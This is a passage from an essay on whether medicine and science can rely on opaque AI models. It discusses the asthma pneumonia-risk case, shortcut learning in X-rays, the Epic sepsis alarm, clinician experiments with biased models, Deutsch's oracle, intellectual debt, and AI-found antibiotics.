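Alex John London draws a different lesson from the case. He argues that the model was right about asthma when predicting who will die under normal care, and wrong only when used to predict who would be safe without that care. The same problem affects many patients without asthma, because everyone's chance of survival depends partly on treatment. London thinks the case supports the rule that hospitals should use a model only for decisions on which researchers have validated it. Caruana partly agrees, since his slides call the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

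London is right that nobody should have used those data to decide whom to send home without further testing. But experienced researchers had planned a clinical trial to do almost exactly that, and they noticed the problem because they could read a rule. London also warns that a readable model can mislead people into treating a correlation as a cause. That danger is real, but this rule was so implausible that it made the researchers doubt the correlation was causal.

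Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of interpretable model. It calculates a patient's risk score by adding separate terms:

score = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of items

Each *f* is a curve that doctors can look at on a graph. The age curve, for example, is low for patients under 50 and highest from about 85. A pair term covers two items that matter together, such as age and cancer. If a curve looks wrong, doctors can redraw it or remove it without retraining everything else.

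The new, readable model scored 0.857 and logistic regression scored 0.843, on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every patient correctly. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model was nearly as accurate as the neural network.

The newer model found the asthma pattern again, and also gave lower risk scores to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients got help sooner and were treated more aggressively. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learnt similar things about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based program had produced no such rules. That program was readable, yet it exposed only one fault and left others hidden for twenty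 years. Someone also has to decide which strange patterns are mistakes. Doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous, but a pattern that nobody expected might be a discovery, and removing it would then make the model worse.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. Anyone who ranked the X-rays only by source could have placed a patient with pneumonia above one without it about 86% of the time.

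A neural network could do that sorting almost perfectly. X-rays contain traces of where and how they were taken, such as the small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. A network can also learn to recognise images from portable scanners, which staff often bring to patients too ill to walk to the X-ray department. Researchers call such clues shortcuts, because they help a model get the right answer in its training data without detecting the disease.

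Validation exposed this fault only because the team included pictures from a third source, in Indiana. The network scored 0.82 on those, compared with 0.93 on new pictures from the original two sources, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. More testing at the first two would only have made the researchers more confident in a misleading result. Once they suspected a shortcut, they looked for it with heat maps, a form of explanation that colours the parts of a picture that most influence the output. The maps showed that the corners of the pictures, where the markers often were, helped the network to identify the hospital.

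### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, also supplied a model to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At these rates, about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays would involve sepsis. The model would flag about 22 of those patients, miss 44, and raise false alarms for nearly 160 others.

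Doctors who used the sepsis model every day hadn't recognised how poor it was. They saw one alert at a time, and an alert for a patient without sepsis might only have seemed cautious. They saw no alert for patients the model missed, so an explanation attached to each alert wouldn't have helped with those patients. Someone had to count the cases to find out how poorly the model performed, and any hospital with good records could have done so before switching it on.

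The Epic model was also fairly simple, a form of logistic regression. Outsiders couldn't follow it mainly because Epic treated it as proprietary. If Epic had published the weights, outside experts might have noticed weaknesses earlier, but a hospital can't work out from the weights alone how many of its own patients the model will miss.

Outside testing can also fail if it checks the wrong outcome. Sánchez describes a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. It predicted cost well, but American hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as less in need. Researchers found the fault by comparing its scores with how ill patients were. They estimated that predicting illness instead of cost would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could find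 the fault without understanding the program's calculations, but they had to question whether cost was the right thing to predict.

### Is a record of reliability enough?

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma think that doctors can have good reason to trust a system they can't understand. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones. We trust a good thermometer for this reason even if we couldn't build one. To judge whether software is reliable, people can check whether its code does what its designers intended, whether its outputs match real outcomes, whether small changes in the data greatly change its outputs, how well it and similar systems have worked before, and what experts in the field think of it.

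Reliabilism explains well why the MASAI radiologists could rely on their software, and what was missing at the hospitals that used the Epic model, which had long been in use without a record of measured success. The asthma case is harder for reliabilism because the neural network would have passed most tests that its developers could run on old records, yet was unsafe for deciding whom to send home. Reliabilists can reply, as London does, that the network was reliable at a different task. But people can test for the right task only after they notice that the data bear on a different question, and in this case a readable rule helped them notice.

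Durán and Jongsma also distinguish trusting an output from acting on it. A program may correctly predict that an operation would give a patient the best chance of living five more years, but the patient may care more about avoiding months in hospital. So even if the system is completely reliable, the doctor can't decide what to do from its output alone.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

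Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* quotes her argument that they are also easier to improve, because analysts can see what went wrong and prepare the data better for the next version. This benefit could outweigh a small loss of accuracy. In the pneumonia study, for example, the researchers found several faults by reading the curves and lost hardly any accuracy.

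Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes where an interpretable model does as well seems reasonable for tables of ages, diagnoses and blood tests. The evidence is weaker for images, though Rudin cites studies in which researchers made image-reading networks easier to interpret with little loss of accuracy. But an interpretable mammography system would still need a trial like MASAI before a hospital could know it was as good, and in the meantime women would go without a tool that has already been through such a trial.

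Many developers instead keep the black-box model and add an explanation of its output afterwards. Two articles published in 2021 argue that these explanations tell doctors less than they seem to. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to the hazy patch that worries the radiologist, or to something irrelevant in the same place. The radiologist assumes it was the patch, because that is what she would have noticed, so the map makes her more confident without giving her a good reason.

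Boris Babic and colleagues make a related objection. A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Even if their outputs nearly always match, the second model doesn't show why the first produced its output. Several simple models could imitate the same black box about equally well and lead to different explanations. Both groups would rather developers test their systems thoroughly than produce explanations for doctors at the bedside.

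Heat maps can still be useful despite this criticism. Zech's team of engineers and doctors learnt something from them, but they had plenty of time and were looking for a fault across thousands of pictures. A doctor on a busy ward sees one map for one patient and has to decide quickly whether to believe the output.

### An experiment with biased models

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice when an AI system is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians studied descriptions and X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged how likely each of three diseases was to have caused it. They judged two cases without AI, then six with an AI prediction. Half of the clinicians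 also saw a heat map meant to explain each prediction.

For three of the six cases, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model. For the other three, they came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how that model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as thin bones, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the maps should have realised that something was wrong.

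| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 2.9 points better | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Accurate model with heat map | 4.4 points better | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | 11.3 points worse | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Biased model with heat map | 9.1 points worse | 4.9 to 13.2 |

Heat maps may have reduced the damage from the biased models. The estimated reduction was 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points more damage to 7.2 points less. Even if the true benefit was near the top of that range, the clinicians would have done better without AI.

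The experiment was limited because the clinicians judged written cases instead of treating patients, and they saw each model only a few times. In half of the cases with AI, the predictions came from a biased model, a far higher share than a hospital should encounter. The study also tested only heat maps, so it is strong evidence against relying on them as a safety measure, but not against every way of making a model understandable. A doctor who could read "age over 80: add 3 points for pneumonia" might have caught the bias immediately.

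Later studies give some support to that idea. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI that reads medical images. Explanations that highlighted part of an image often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but less clearly improved their decisions. Explanations that used similar past cases or medical concepts did better in several studies. The reviewers call this evidence fragile, and many of the studies were small. In one of them, AI raised the scores of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations did not significantly raise them further.

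*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes an experiment in which explanations did help clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. It also found that some clinicians relied too much on AI when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong predictions reduced users' confidence nearly three times as much when they came with an explanation. Explanations should have this effect, but the study had too few users to be sure that they did.

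### Accurate tools in doctors' hands

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard accuse London of assuming that a more accurate tool will do patients more good. Some pathologists told researchers that they wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For that job, knowing why the software had picked an area might matter more to them than a small gain in accuracy. People also tend to reject a program's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake, especially if they find the program opaque.

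In one trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without help from GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023. Sánchez reports that the doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This supports the view that hospitals shouldn't choose a system by its accuracy alone. But it doesn't show that explanations would close the gap between GPT-4 and the doctors using it, since GPT-4 can give reasons in fluent English for anything it suggests. A reason that sounds good is hard to check without working through the whole case again.

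The result may not hold for newer systems. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, found that doctors more often had the right diagnosis among their top three when an AI assistant helped them during a simulated consultation. Most of the benefit came in difficult cases. Doctors also seemed to adopt some of the assistant's mistakes, though the study was too small to confirm this.

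Doctors can also trust a tool too much. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, after ten correct ones to build confidence, so real software should mislead people much less often. Training may not solve the problem. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training about AI, those given deliberately wrong advice still reasoned less accurately.

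Opacity can't be the only reason doctors follow wrong advice from AI, because they also follow wrong advice from people. Identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Software can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Of the cancers that one program failed to mark, ten British screening readers spotted a median of 71% by themselves, but only 39% when they used the program.

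Using AI may also weaken the skills that doctors need to check it. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, by passing a camera through the bowel. In one randomised trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it. But at four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this fall as an early warning, because the study only compared the three months before with the three months after, and the patients or the season may have differed.

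If both figures applied to the same clinic, its patients as a whole would still benefit as long as doctors used the software for at least three in ten of them. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different countries and kinds of study. It also leaves out times when the software fails in some new way and the doctor no longer notices. A skilled doctor who can look at the same picture is an important safeguard in the argument for opaque tools. A hospital that relies on this safeguard has to make sure its doctors keep practising without the software.

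### What doctors owe patients

Berman Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University in China, argues that doctors may wrong their patients by relying on a tool that cannot explain itself, even if it is reliable and they use it well. Chan thinks that good care must be effective and respect patients' dignity and autonomy, and that doctors can't provide it unless they can explain their diagnoses and the treatments they recommend. An explanation can help a patient who doesn't believe she is seriously ill to accept the diagnosis in time for treatment. If she has to choose between treatments, she needs to know why each is an option. She is also more likely to put up with unpleasant side effects if she understands why the treatment is worth it.

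Chan allows two exceptions. Doctors may use a black box as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if they can confirm its suggestions themselves. They may also use one, with consent, when the patient's outlook is so bad that there is little to lose.

These exceptions cover a lot of medical AI. The MASAI software falls under the first, because a radiologist examines every mammogram and doctors confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy. The patient can then learn why her doctors believe she has cancer. The software helped someone look in the right place, and she no more needs to know its reasons than she needs to know what first caught the radiologist's eye.

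Chan also replies to the comparison with lithium that a doctor who prescribes it knows which facts about her patient make it suitable, but may not know which facts led a black box to recommend a treatment. This argument gives doctors no reason to reject an AI-discovered drug that has passed its trials, because they can explain choosing it in the same way they explain choosing lithium.

But a patient can have a good reason to accept advice without knowing how it was reached. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish an explanation, which describes how a judgement came about, from a justification, which gives reasons to think it is a good one. "This program was right for 90 of the last 100 patients like you" is part of a justification, although it explains nothing about the patient's body. Patients may often prefer such a justification to a clear explanation from a less accurate source. The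 three philosophers themselves cite a study in which members of the public were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

Doctors may also have to justify their decisions in court. They could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims against the English health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and not to give the software's output as the only reason.

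That advice is easy to follow for a mammogram, but much harder when a program predicts something that nobody can check yet. Suppose a program gives a man a 70% chance of dying within a year, and his doctor has to decide whether to suggest stopping a painful treatment. She can't do a biopsy to confirm the prediction. She can tell him how often the program has been right about similar patients, if someone has measured that, but she can't explain why it gave him a 70% chance.

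## What does science lose when it gets answers without explanations?

Scientists may soon have the same problem as a doctor who can't say why a program gave her patient a 70% chance of dying, but on a much larger scale. If opaque systems keep producing correct predictions, cures and theorems, people could end up relying on many results that nobody understands. Some think this would defeat the purpose of science, while others think explanations would still come, only later than the answers.

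### Deutsch's oracle

In *Opening Paragraphs*, an extract from his book *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines that a visitor from another planet gives us an "oracle" that predicts the result of any possible experiment but explains nothing. According to instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for making predictions, we would then have no further use for theories except as entertainment.

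Deutsch disagrees, because somebody would still have to decide what to ask. If engineers gave the oracle the design of a spaceship, they could learn that the ship would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent the explosion. Nor could the oracle have designed the ship. To improve the design, the engineers would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would save them the cost of laboratories and test flights, but it would not replace their theories.

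Deutsch adds that we already have such an oracle in the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we perform but no explanation. A clinical trial works the same way. Investigators ask what happens when 1,500 people take a molecule, and they get an answer a year or two later. That answer alone does little to help them choose the next molecule.

Deutsch thinks scientists choose between theories mainly by looking for good explanations. For example, anyone could test the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold, but probably nobody ever will, because it doesn't explain how the grass would work. There are endless theories like this one, so scientists have to reject nearly all of them without testing them.

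This argument is weaker when experiments are cheap. In phenotypic screening, laboratories test thousands of compounds on cells without a good reason to expect any particular one to work. Some AI systems also propose designs, which Deutsch's oracle could not do. A program could generate a thousand variations on the exploding spaceship, use the oracle to predict how far each would fly, and repeat the process with variations on the best one. Evolution produced wings in roughly this way, through a process that involved no understanding.

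However, a blind search can cover only a negligible fraction of the possible drugs. Chemists often put the number of drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰, and a computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10²⁶. Something has to direct the search, but it might be a pattern that a neural network has learnt rather than a theory that a person can state. Deutsch's example shows that discovery needs something besides prediction, but it doesn't show that only human explanations can provide it.

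In a later paper, Deutsch (2016) goes further and claims that no prediction can be entirely free of explanation. To test a theory, we need to know which other factors could distort the result, and we can't know that without some explanation. Randomisation partly solves this problem, but investigators still rely on theory to decide how long a trial should last and what to measure.

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning isn't free of theory. Researchers bring in assumptions when they define a problem, select data, design a model and decide how to evaluate it. Those who believe their results come from the data alone are more likely to mistake one of their own arbitrary choices for a discovery.

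### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for relying on an answer that works before anybody knows why. For example, the drug modafinil keeps people awake, but according to its American label, nobody knows how. The debt can be worthwhile, because patients benefit now and scientists can work out the explanation later. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. But he worries that society will take on far more of this debt than it realises, now that machine learning produces unexplained answers in so many fields.

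Without explanations, science loses some of its ability to predict when an answer will fail. According to Zittrain, people who have a theory can often tell when it is about to stop working. Penicillin, for instance, kills bacteria by interfering with how they build their cell walls. Mycoplasma, which can cause pneumonia, has no cell wall, so a doctor who knows both facts can tell before treating anyone that penicillin won't work against it. If nobody knew how penicillin worked, doctors would have to learn this from patients who didn't recover.

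When no theory explains why a system works, its failures can be hard to predict. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. The system had been very accurate on ordinary pictures, but no one could say in advance which unusual ones it would get wrong.

Doctors who have a theory can still miss a danger, though. The theory that raising HDL cholesterol would prevent heart disease gave them no reason to expect the harm torcetrapib caused. People can also monitor a black box without understanding it, by comparing its predictions with what happens. They will usually discover a fault later than someone with a good theory would, and that delay matters much more when results take ten years than when they arrive the next day. Zittrain's argument is therefore strongest for treatments whose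 harms develop slowly.

Zittrain also worries that intellectual debts can interact, as when patients take unexplained drugs together. He shows how this happens in software with the example of a used biology book on Amazon. One seller always set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, while the rival always set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%, until the cheapest copy cost more than $1.7 million. Because both rules were simple, the biologist Michael Eisen could work out the cause from a few days' prices. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might never have found it.

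Zittrain worries most that nobody will go back and find the missing explanations. Companies own much of the data and may be content with answers that work, while the academics who would like to find the theory can't get at the data. Drug companies have one reason to look for a mechanism early, since the FDA may accept a single trial when the mechanism is clear. They have less reason once the drug is on sale. Zittrain proposes keeping track of where people rely on unexplained answers, and depositing copies of hidden datasets and algorithms, so that researchers can see which unexplained answers are the most dangerous. For drugs, labels that list the mechanism as unknown are a start.

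### Prediction mistaken for understanding

Scientists will find it hard to fill a gap in their understanding if nobody has noticed it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. Psychologists have found such illusions in other settings. In one experiment, people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon thought they understood it better themselves, although they had learnt nothing about it. In another, students who answered test questions with AI's help overestimated their own knowledge.

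Among scientists, the illusion can take the form of treating a model that predicts accurately as if it showed what causes what. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) demonstrated how wrong this can be. They simulated the orbits of planets in a huge number of solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict where each planet would go next. It did this very well, even for solar systems it had not encountered in training. All the orbits followed Newton's law of gravity:

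*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To test whether the transformer had learnt this law, the researchers trained it a little further, on forces instead of positions. It predicted the forces badly, though a model that already used gravity to predict orbits should have learnt to do so easily. When the researchers looked for a formula that would reproduce its predictions, they got a different nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems.

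The transformer predicted orbits accurately, but it had apparently learnt rules of thumb that worked for little else. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, which is a large part of its value. A neural network with a different design or training might discover the law, but the experiment shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a model has done so.

Messeri and Crockett also fear that AI will narrow the range of questions scientists ask. They compare this to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. If AI tools work best on questions with plenty of numerical data, researchers may study those and come to think they have covered everything worth testing. Better software won't necessarily help, because researchers may trust a more convincing tool more than they should.

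*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) analysed 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that mention machine-learning or related statistical techniques. It found that since about 2015, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole, while linear and logistic regression have lost ground in medicine and other fields that traditionally valued interpretable methods. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in large language models, many of them commercial systems whose data and inner workings researchers can't examine. The paper also cites a study by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI draws scientists towards topics that already have a lot of data.

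These figures are a rough guide to what scientists are trying to do. Méndez Isla and colleagues count every use of logistic regression as an attempt to understand how factors are related, but people also use it purely to predict. Epic's sepsis model, for example, was a form of logistic regression that outsiders couldn't inspect. A method's share of a fast-growing literature can also fall while the number of people using it rises. Most of the experiments Messeri and Crockett cite on the illusions tested students or members of the public. Specialists working in their own field may be harder to fool, and Messeri and Crockett agree that the risk is lower there.

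### When opacity does no harm

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, asked colleagues in physics and engineering why they avoided deep learning. Most said they wouldn't know how to interpret the results. In a 2019 defence of black boxes, Holm called this an important objection but thought it went too far. In Holm's field, someone has to trace the objects in microscope images of a material by hand, work so slow that students plan their doctorates to avoid it. A neural network makes some mistakes, but a few wrong pixels do almost no harm. Holm would also accept a black box when mistakes are serious, as long as nothing else gives better results.

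A black box can also lead researchers to new questions. Researchers trained a network on photographs of the retina and found that it could tell men from women, which no eye specialist had known was possible. Others then began to investigate how male and female retinas differ. They needed other methods for that, and Holm accepts that a black box can't reveal causes by itself.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that we can use a model to understand something in the world without knowing exactly how the model works, but we need evidence that connects the model to the world. Her main comparison is with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even this mild preference produces a segregated board.

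People can learn from Schelling's model of segregation without following every coin, whether a computer or a person moves the coins. Schelling showed how segregation could arise, but researchers needed evidence about where people choose to live to find out whether it arose this way in real cities. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

Sullivan applies the idea to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. They then tested its predictions of 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, on a further 76,214 patients, and it did better than the methods they compared it with. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Yet the researchers learned that a single model can predict many diseases from ordinary records, and that past records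 contain signs of who will develop schizophrenia. Sullivan thinks they would be more likely to find out why by gathering evidence about schizophrenia than by studying the network's millions of connections.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) replies that Sullivan still overstates how much such models explain. The models are already connected to the world, since researchers build them from data about it, but nobody knows the causal mechanism behind the patterns they find. Jensen compares them to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining what produces it. Astronomers could use Kepler's laws, a classic example, to predict the planets' positions for decades before Newton explained in 1687 why the planets move that way.

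Jensen's description seems closer to the problem in medicine. Deep Patient could predict schizophrenia perfectly and still leave doctors with no idea how to prevent it, because they wouldn't know whether any item in the records was a cause. But Jensen and Sullivan would probably recommend much the same work, which is to collect evidence about the disease itself. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan also accepts that researchers need stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model when a mistake would have worse consequences.

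*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) distinguishes between the jobs a model can do in a physics experiment. Suppose a model sorts particle collisions and keeps 60% of the interesting ones when a better model would keep 80%. Physicists then have to record about a third more collisions to find the same number of interesting ones, but they won't announce a false discovery as long as they know how many the model misses. The same applies to a model that suggests where to look, if they test its suggestions on fresh data.

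A network that ranks molecules for a drug company does a similar job. If it ranks them badly, the company wastes laboratory time and may miss a good drug, but the company still has to test whatever it chooses.

Grosso and colleagues say that explanations become essential when a model flags something strange. A statistically significant excess of odd collisions could mean a new particle or a faulty detector, and physicists can't tell which until they know what makes the collisions odd. Drug-safety teams face the same problem when software detects more deaths than expected among people taking a drug. The drug may be dangerous, or doctors may be prescribing it to sicker patients.

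Gambhir and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept a black box that imitates a slow but well-understood simulation, since physicists can compare the two. For a scientific discovery, they require that people be able to follow how the model reached its result and connect it to what they already know. Otherwise, the result is only "a contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements". By this standard, a company that finds an unexplained drug has a new treatment, which may be very valuable, but not yet a scientific discovery.

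### Hurricanes and theorems

Deutsch allows a partial exception for weather forecasting, where a pure prediction might satisfy us almost as well as a theory if it were complete and perfect. Real forecasts aren't, so it helps to know the reasons behind them. When forecasters expect wind tomorrow, we should take more care if it comes from a distant hurricane than from a nearby area of high pressure, because a hurricane may change course.

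Google DeepMind's hurricane model comes close to this exception. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September the model had predicted that season's storm paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead.

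Forecasters can check the model without understanding it, because within five days they know where the storm went. If they run it every six hours, they get 28 forecasts to check from a storm that lasts a week, and more than 300 from a dozen such storms in one season. Forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, so this is less evidence than it sounds, but it is still far more than a drug company could collect about a cancer that takes ten years to appear. Forecasters can also compare the model with others based on the physics of the atmosphere. The model's success is a good argument for using opaque tools whose mistakes show up quickly, but a poor guide to drugs whose worst effects might come after a decade.

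In mathematics, people can check an answer even faster. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

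The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers, about 325, came with proofs that a computer can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Once a proof has passed, we know that the theorem is true even if nobody can follow the proof or say how the model found it. People still have to check that the code states the theorem they meant to prove.

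Mathematicians usually also want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the idea behind one proof may help with the next. A machine's proof can give them that too. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how another OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using methods from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. The model was opaque, but mathematicians could study its argument and use those methods elsewhere.

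An AI-discovered drug comes with much less explanation than a mathematical proof. Chemists know the structure of the molecule, but they aren't given the steps by which it makes a patient better. Medicine also has nothing like Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. The nearest equivalent is a clinical trial, which a useless drug can pass by luck. Grosso and colleagues say physics lacks such a tool too, and that the correctness of an analysis there is a matter of probability and often becomes clear only in hindsight.

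### Can researchers recover the explanation afterwards?

In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues reported that a neural network had found a new antibiotic. They had trained it on about 2,300 compounds, each labelled with whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then used it to search a library of about 6,000 compounds that others had developed. One of its choices, which they named halicin, was first studied as a possible diabetes drug. It looked little like existing antibiotics, and it cured infections in mice.

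The network gave no indication of how halicin killed bacteria, so the team investigated in the laboratory. They looked at which genes bacteria switched on or off in response to the drug, measured changes at the cell membrane and tested the drug at different levels of acidity. The results suggested that halicin disrupts the flow of protons across the membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy. The researchers did not need to understand the network to discover this, because they studied the molecule itself, as they would have if a chemist had found it by accident.

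The explanation immediately helped make sense of why *E. coli* had failed to develop resistance to halicin in a month-long experiment, since bacteria can't easily do without their energy supply. It also gave researchers a safety concern to test. Human mitochondria depend on a flow of protons too, so anyone who wants to give halicin to people knows to check whether it damages mitochondria. Researchers might have thought of this test without the explanation, but they would have had less reason to do it first.

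AI can also help explain how a treatment works. In 2025, Stokes's group at McMaster University in Canada described enterololin, an antibiotic that acts on a narrow group of gut bacteria and spares many others. They found it through an ordinary laboratory screen. To learn how it worked, they used DiffDock, a neural network from MIT that predicts how a molecule will fit a protein. DiffDock predicted that enterololin attaches to part of the machinery that moves certain fatty proteins to the bacterium's outer membrane.

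The group treated this as a guess and tested it by breeding bacteria that could resist the drug. The mutations were in the genes for the same machinery, and other experiments also supported the guess. Stokes says the work took about six months and might otherwise have taken two years. Nobody can fully follow how DiffDock reaches its answers either, but people could understand and test the explanation it produced.

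A more ambitious approach is to look for biology inside the model. Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford University studied ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They separated the network's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, each active for only a few kinds of input. Many features matched things biologists already knew about, such as the places where proteins bind to other molecules. One responded to a protein whose database entry didn't mention the relevant pattern, but another database confirmed that the pattern was there.

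These matches are encouraging, but biologists could confirm them only because they already knew the answers. A feature that matches nothing in the databases could be a discovery or a quirk of the data, and looking more closely at the network may not show which it is.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this problem would remain even with a perfect model and a perfect explanation of it. They describe a chain of approximations:

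nature ← model ← explanation

Scientists call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens in nature, and an explanation of the model faithful if it matches what the model does. Neither test shows whether the model works the way nature does. A model could predict every outcome correctly through a different process, and a faithful explanation would then describe that process instead of nature's.

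Suppose that genes A and B always occur together in a bacterium, but only gene A makes it resistant to a drug. A model that uses only gene B will predict resistance perfectly, and the explanation that the model relies on gene B will be accurate. But a company that develops a treatment to block gene B will waste its money. To find the error, someone has to switch off each gene and test whether the bacterium is still resistant. The pneumonia model had a similar flaw. It did give asthma patients a lower risk, but asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

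Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of models can at most suggest hypotheses. Scientists need outside support, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself, even to treat such a hypothesis as a serious candidate. This seems right, and it matches what successful researchers already do. Stokes's group bred resistant bacteria to test DiffDock's suggestion, and Insilico's team silenced the TNIK gene to test their program's choice of target. The argument is a serious objection to publishing a heat map or a list of features as a finding about nature, but not to using one to decide which experiment to do next.

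Researchers who get an answer without an explanation can't count on finding the explanation later. The antibiotic halicin was a fairly easy case, because bacteria are simple, grow overnight and can be killed by the million. Researchers can't experiment as freely on a patient's brain, and after fifty years of work they still disagree about how the antipsychotic clozapine works.

### Understanding for its own sake

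People give two reasons for wanting explanations, and the reasons have different consequences for medicine. One is that understanding helps us do other things. According to Jeannot, scientists who understand a theory can find its errors, apply it to new problems by analogy, explain it to others and connect it with other fields. Discovering what thalidomide binds to has already helped chemists design new drugs.

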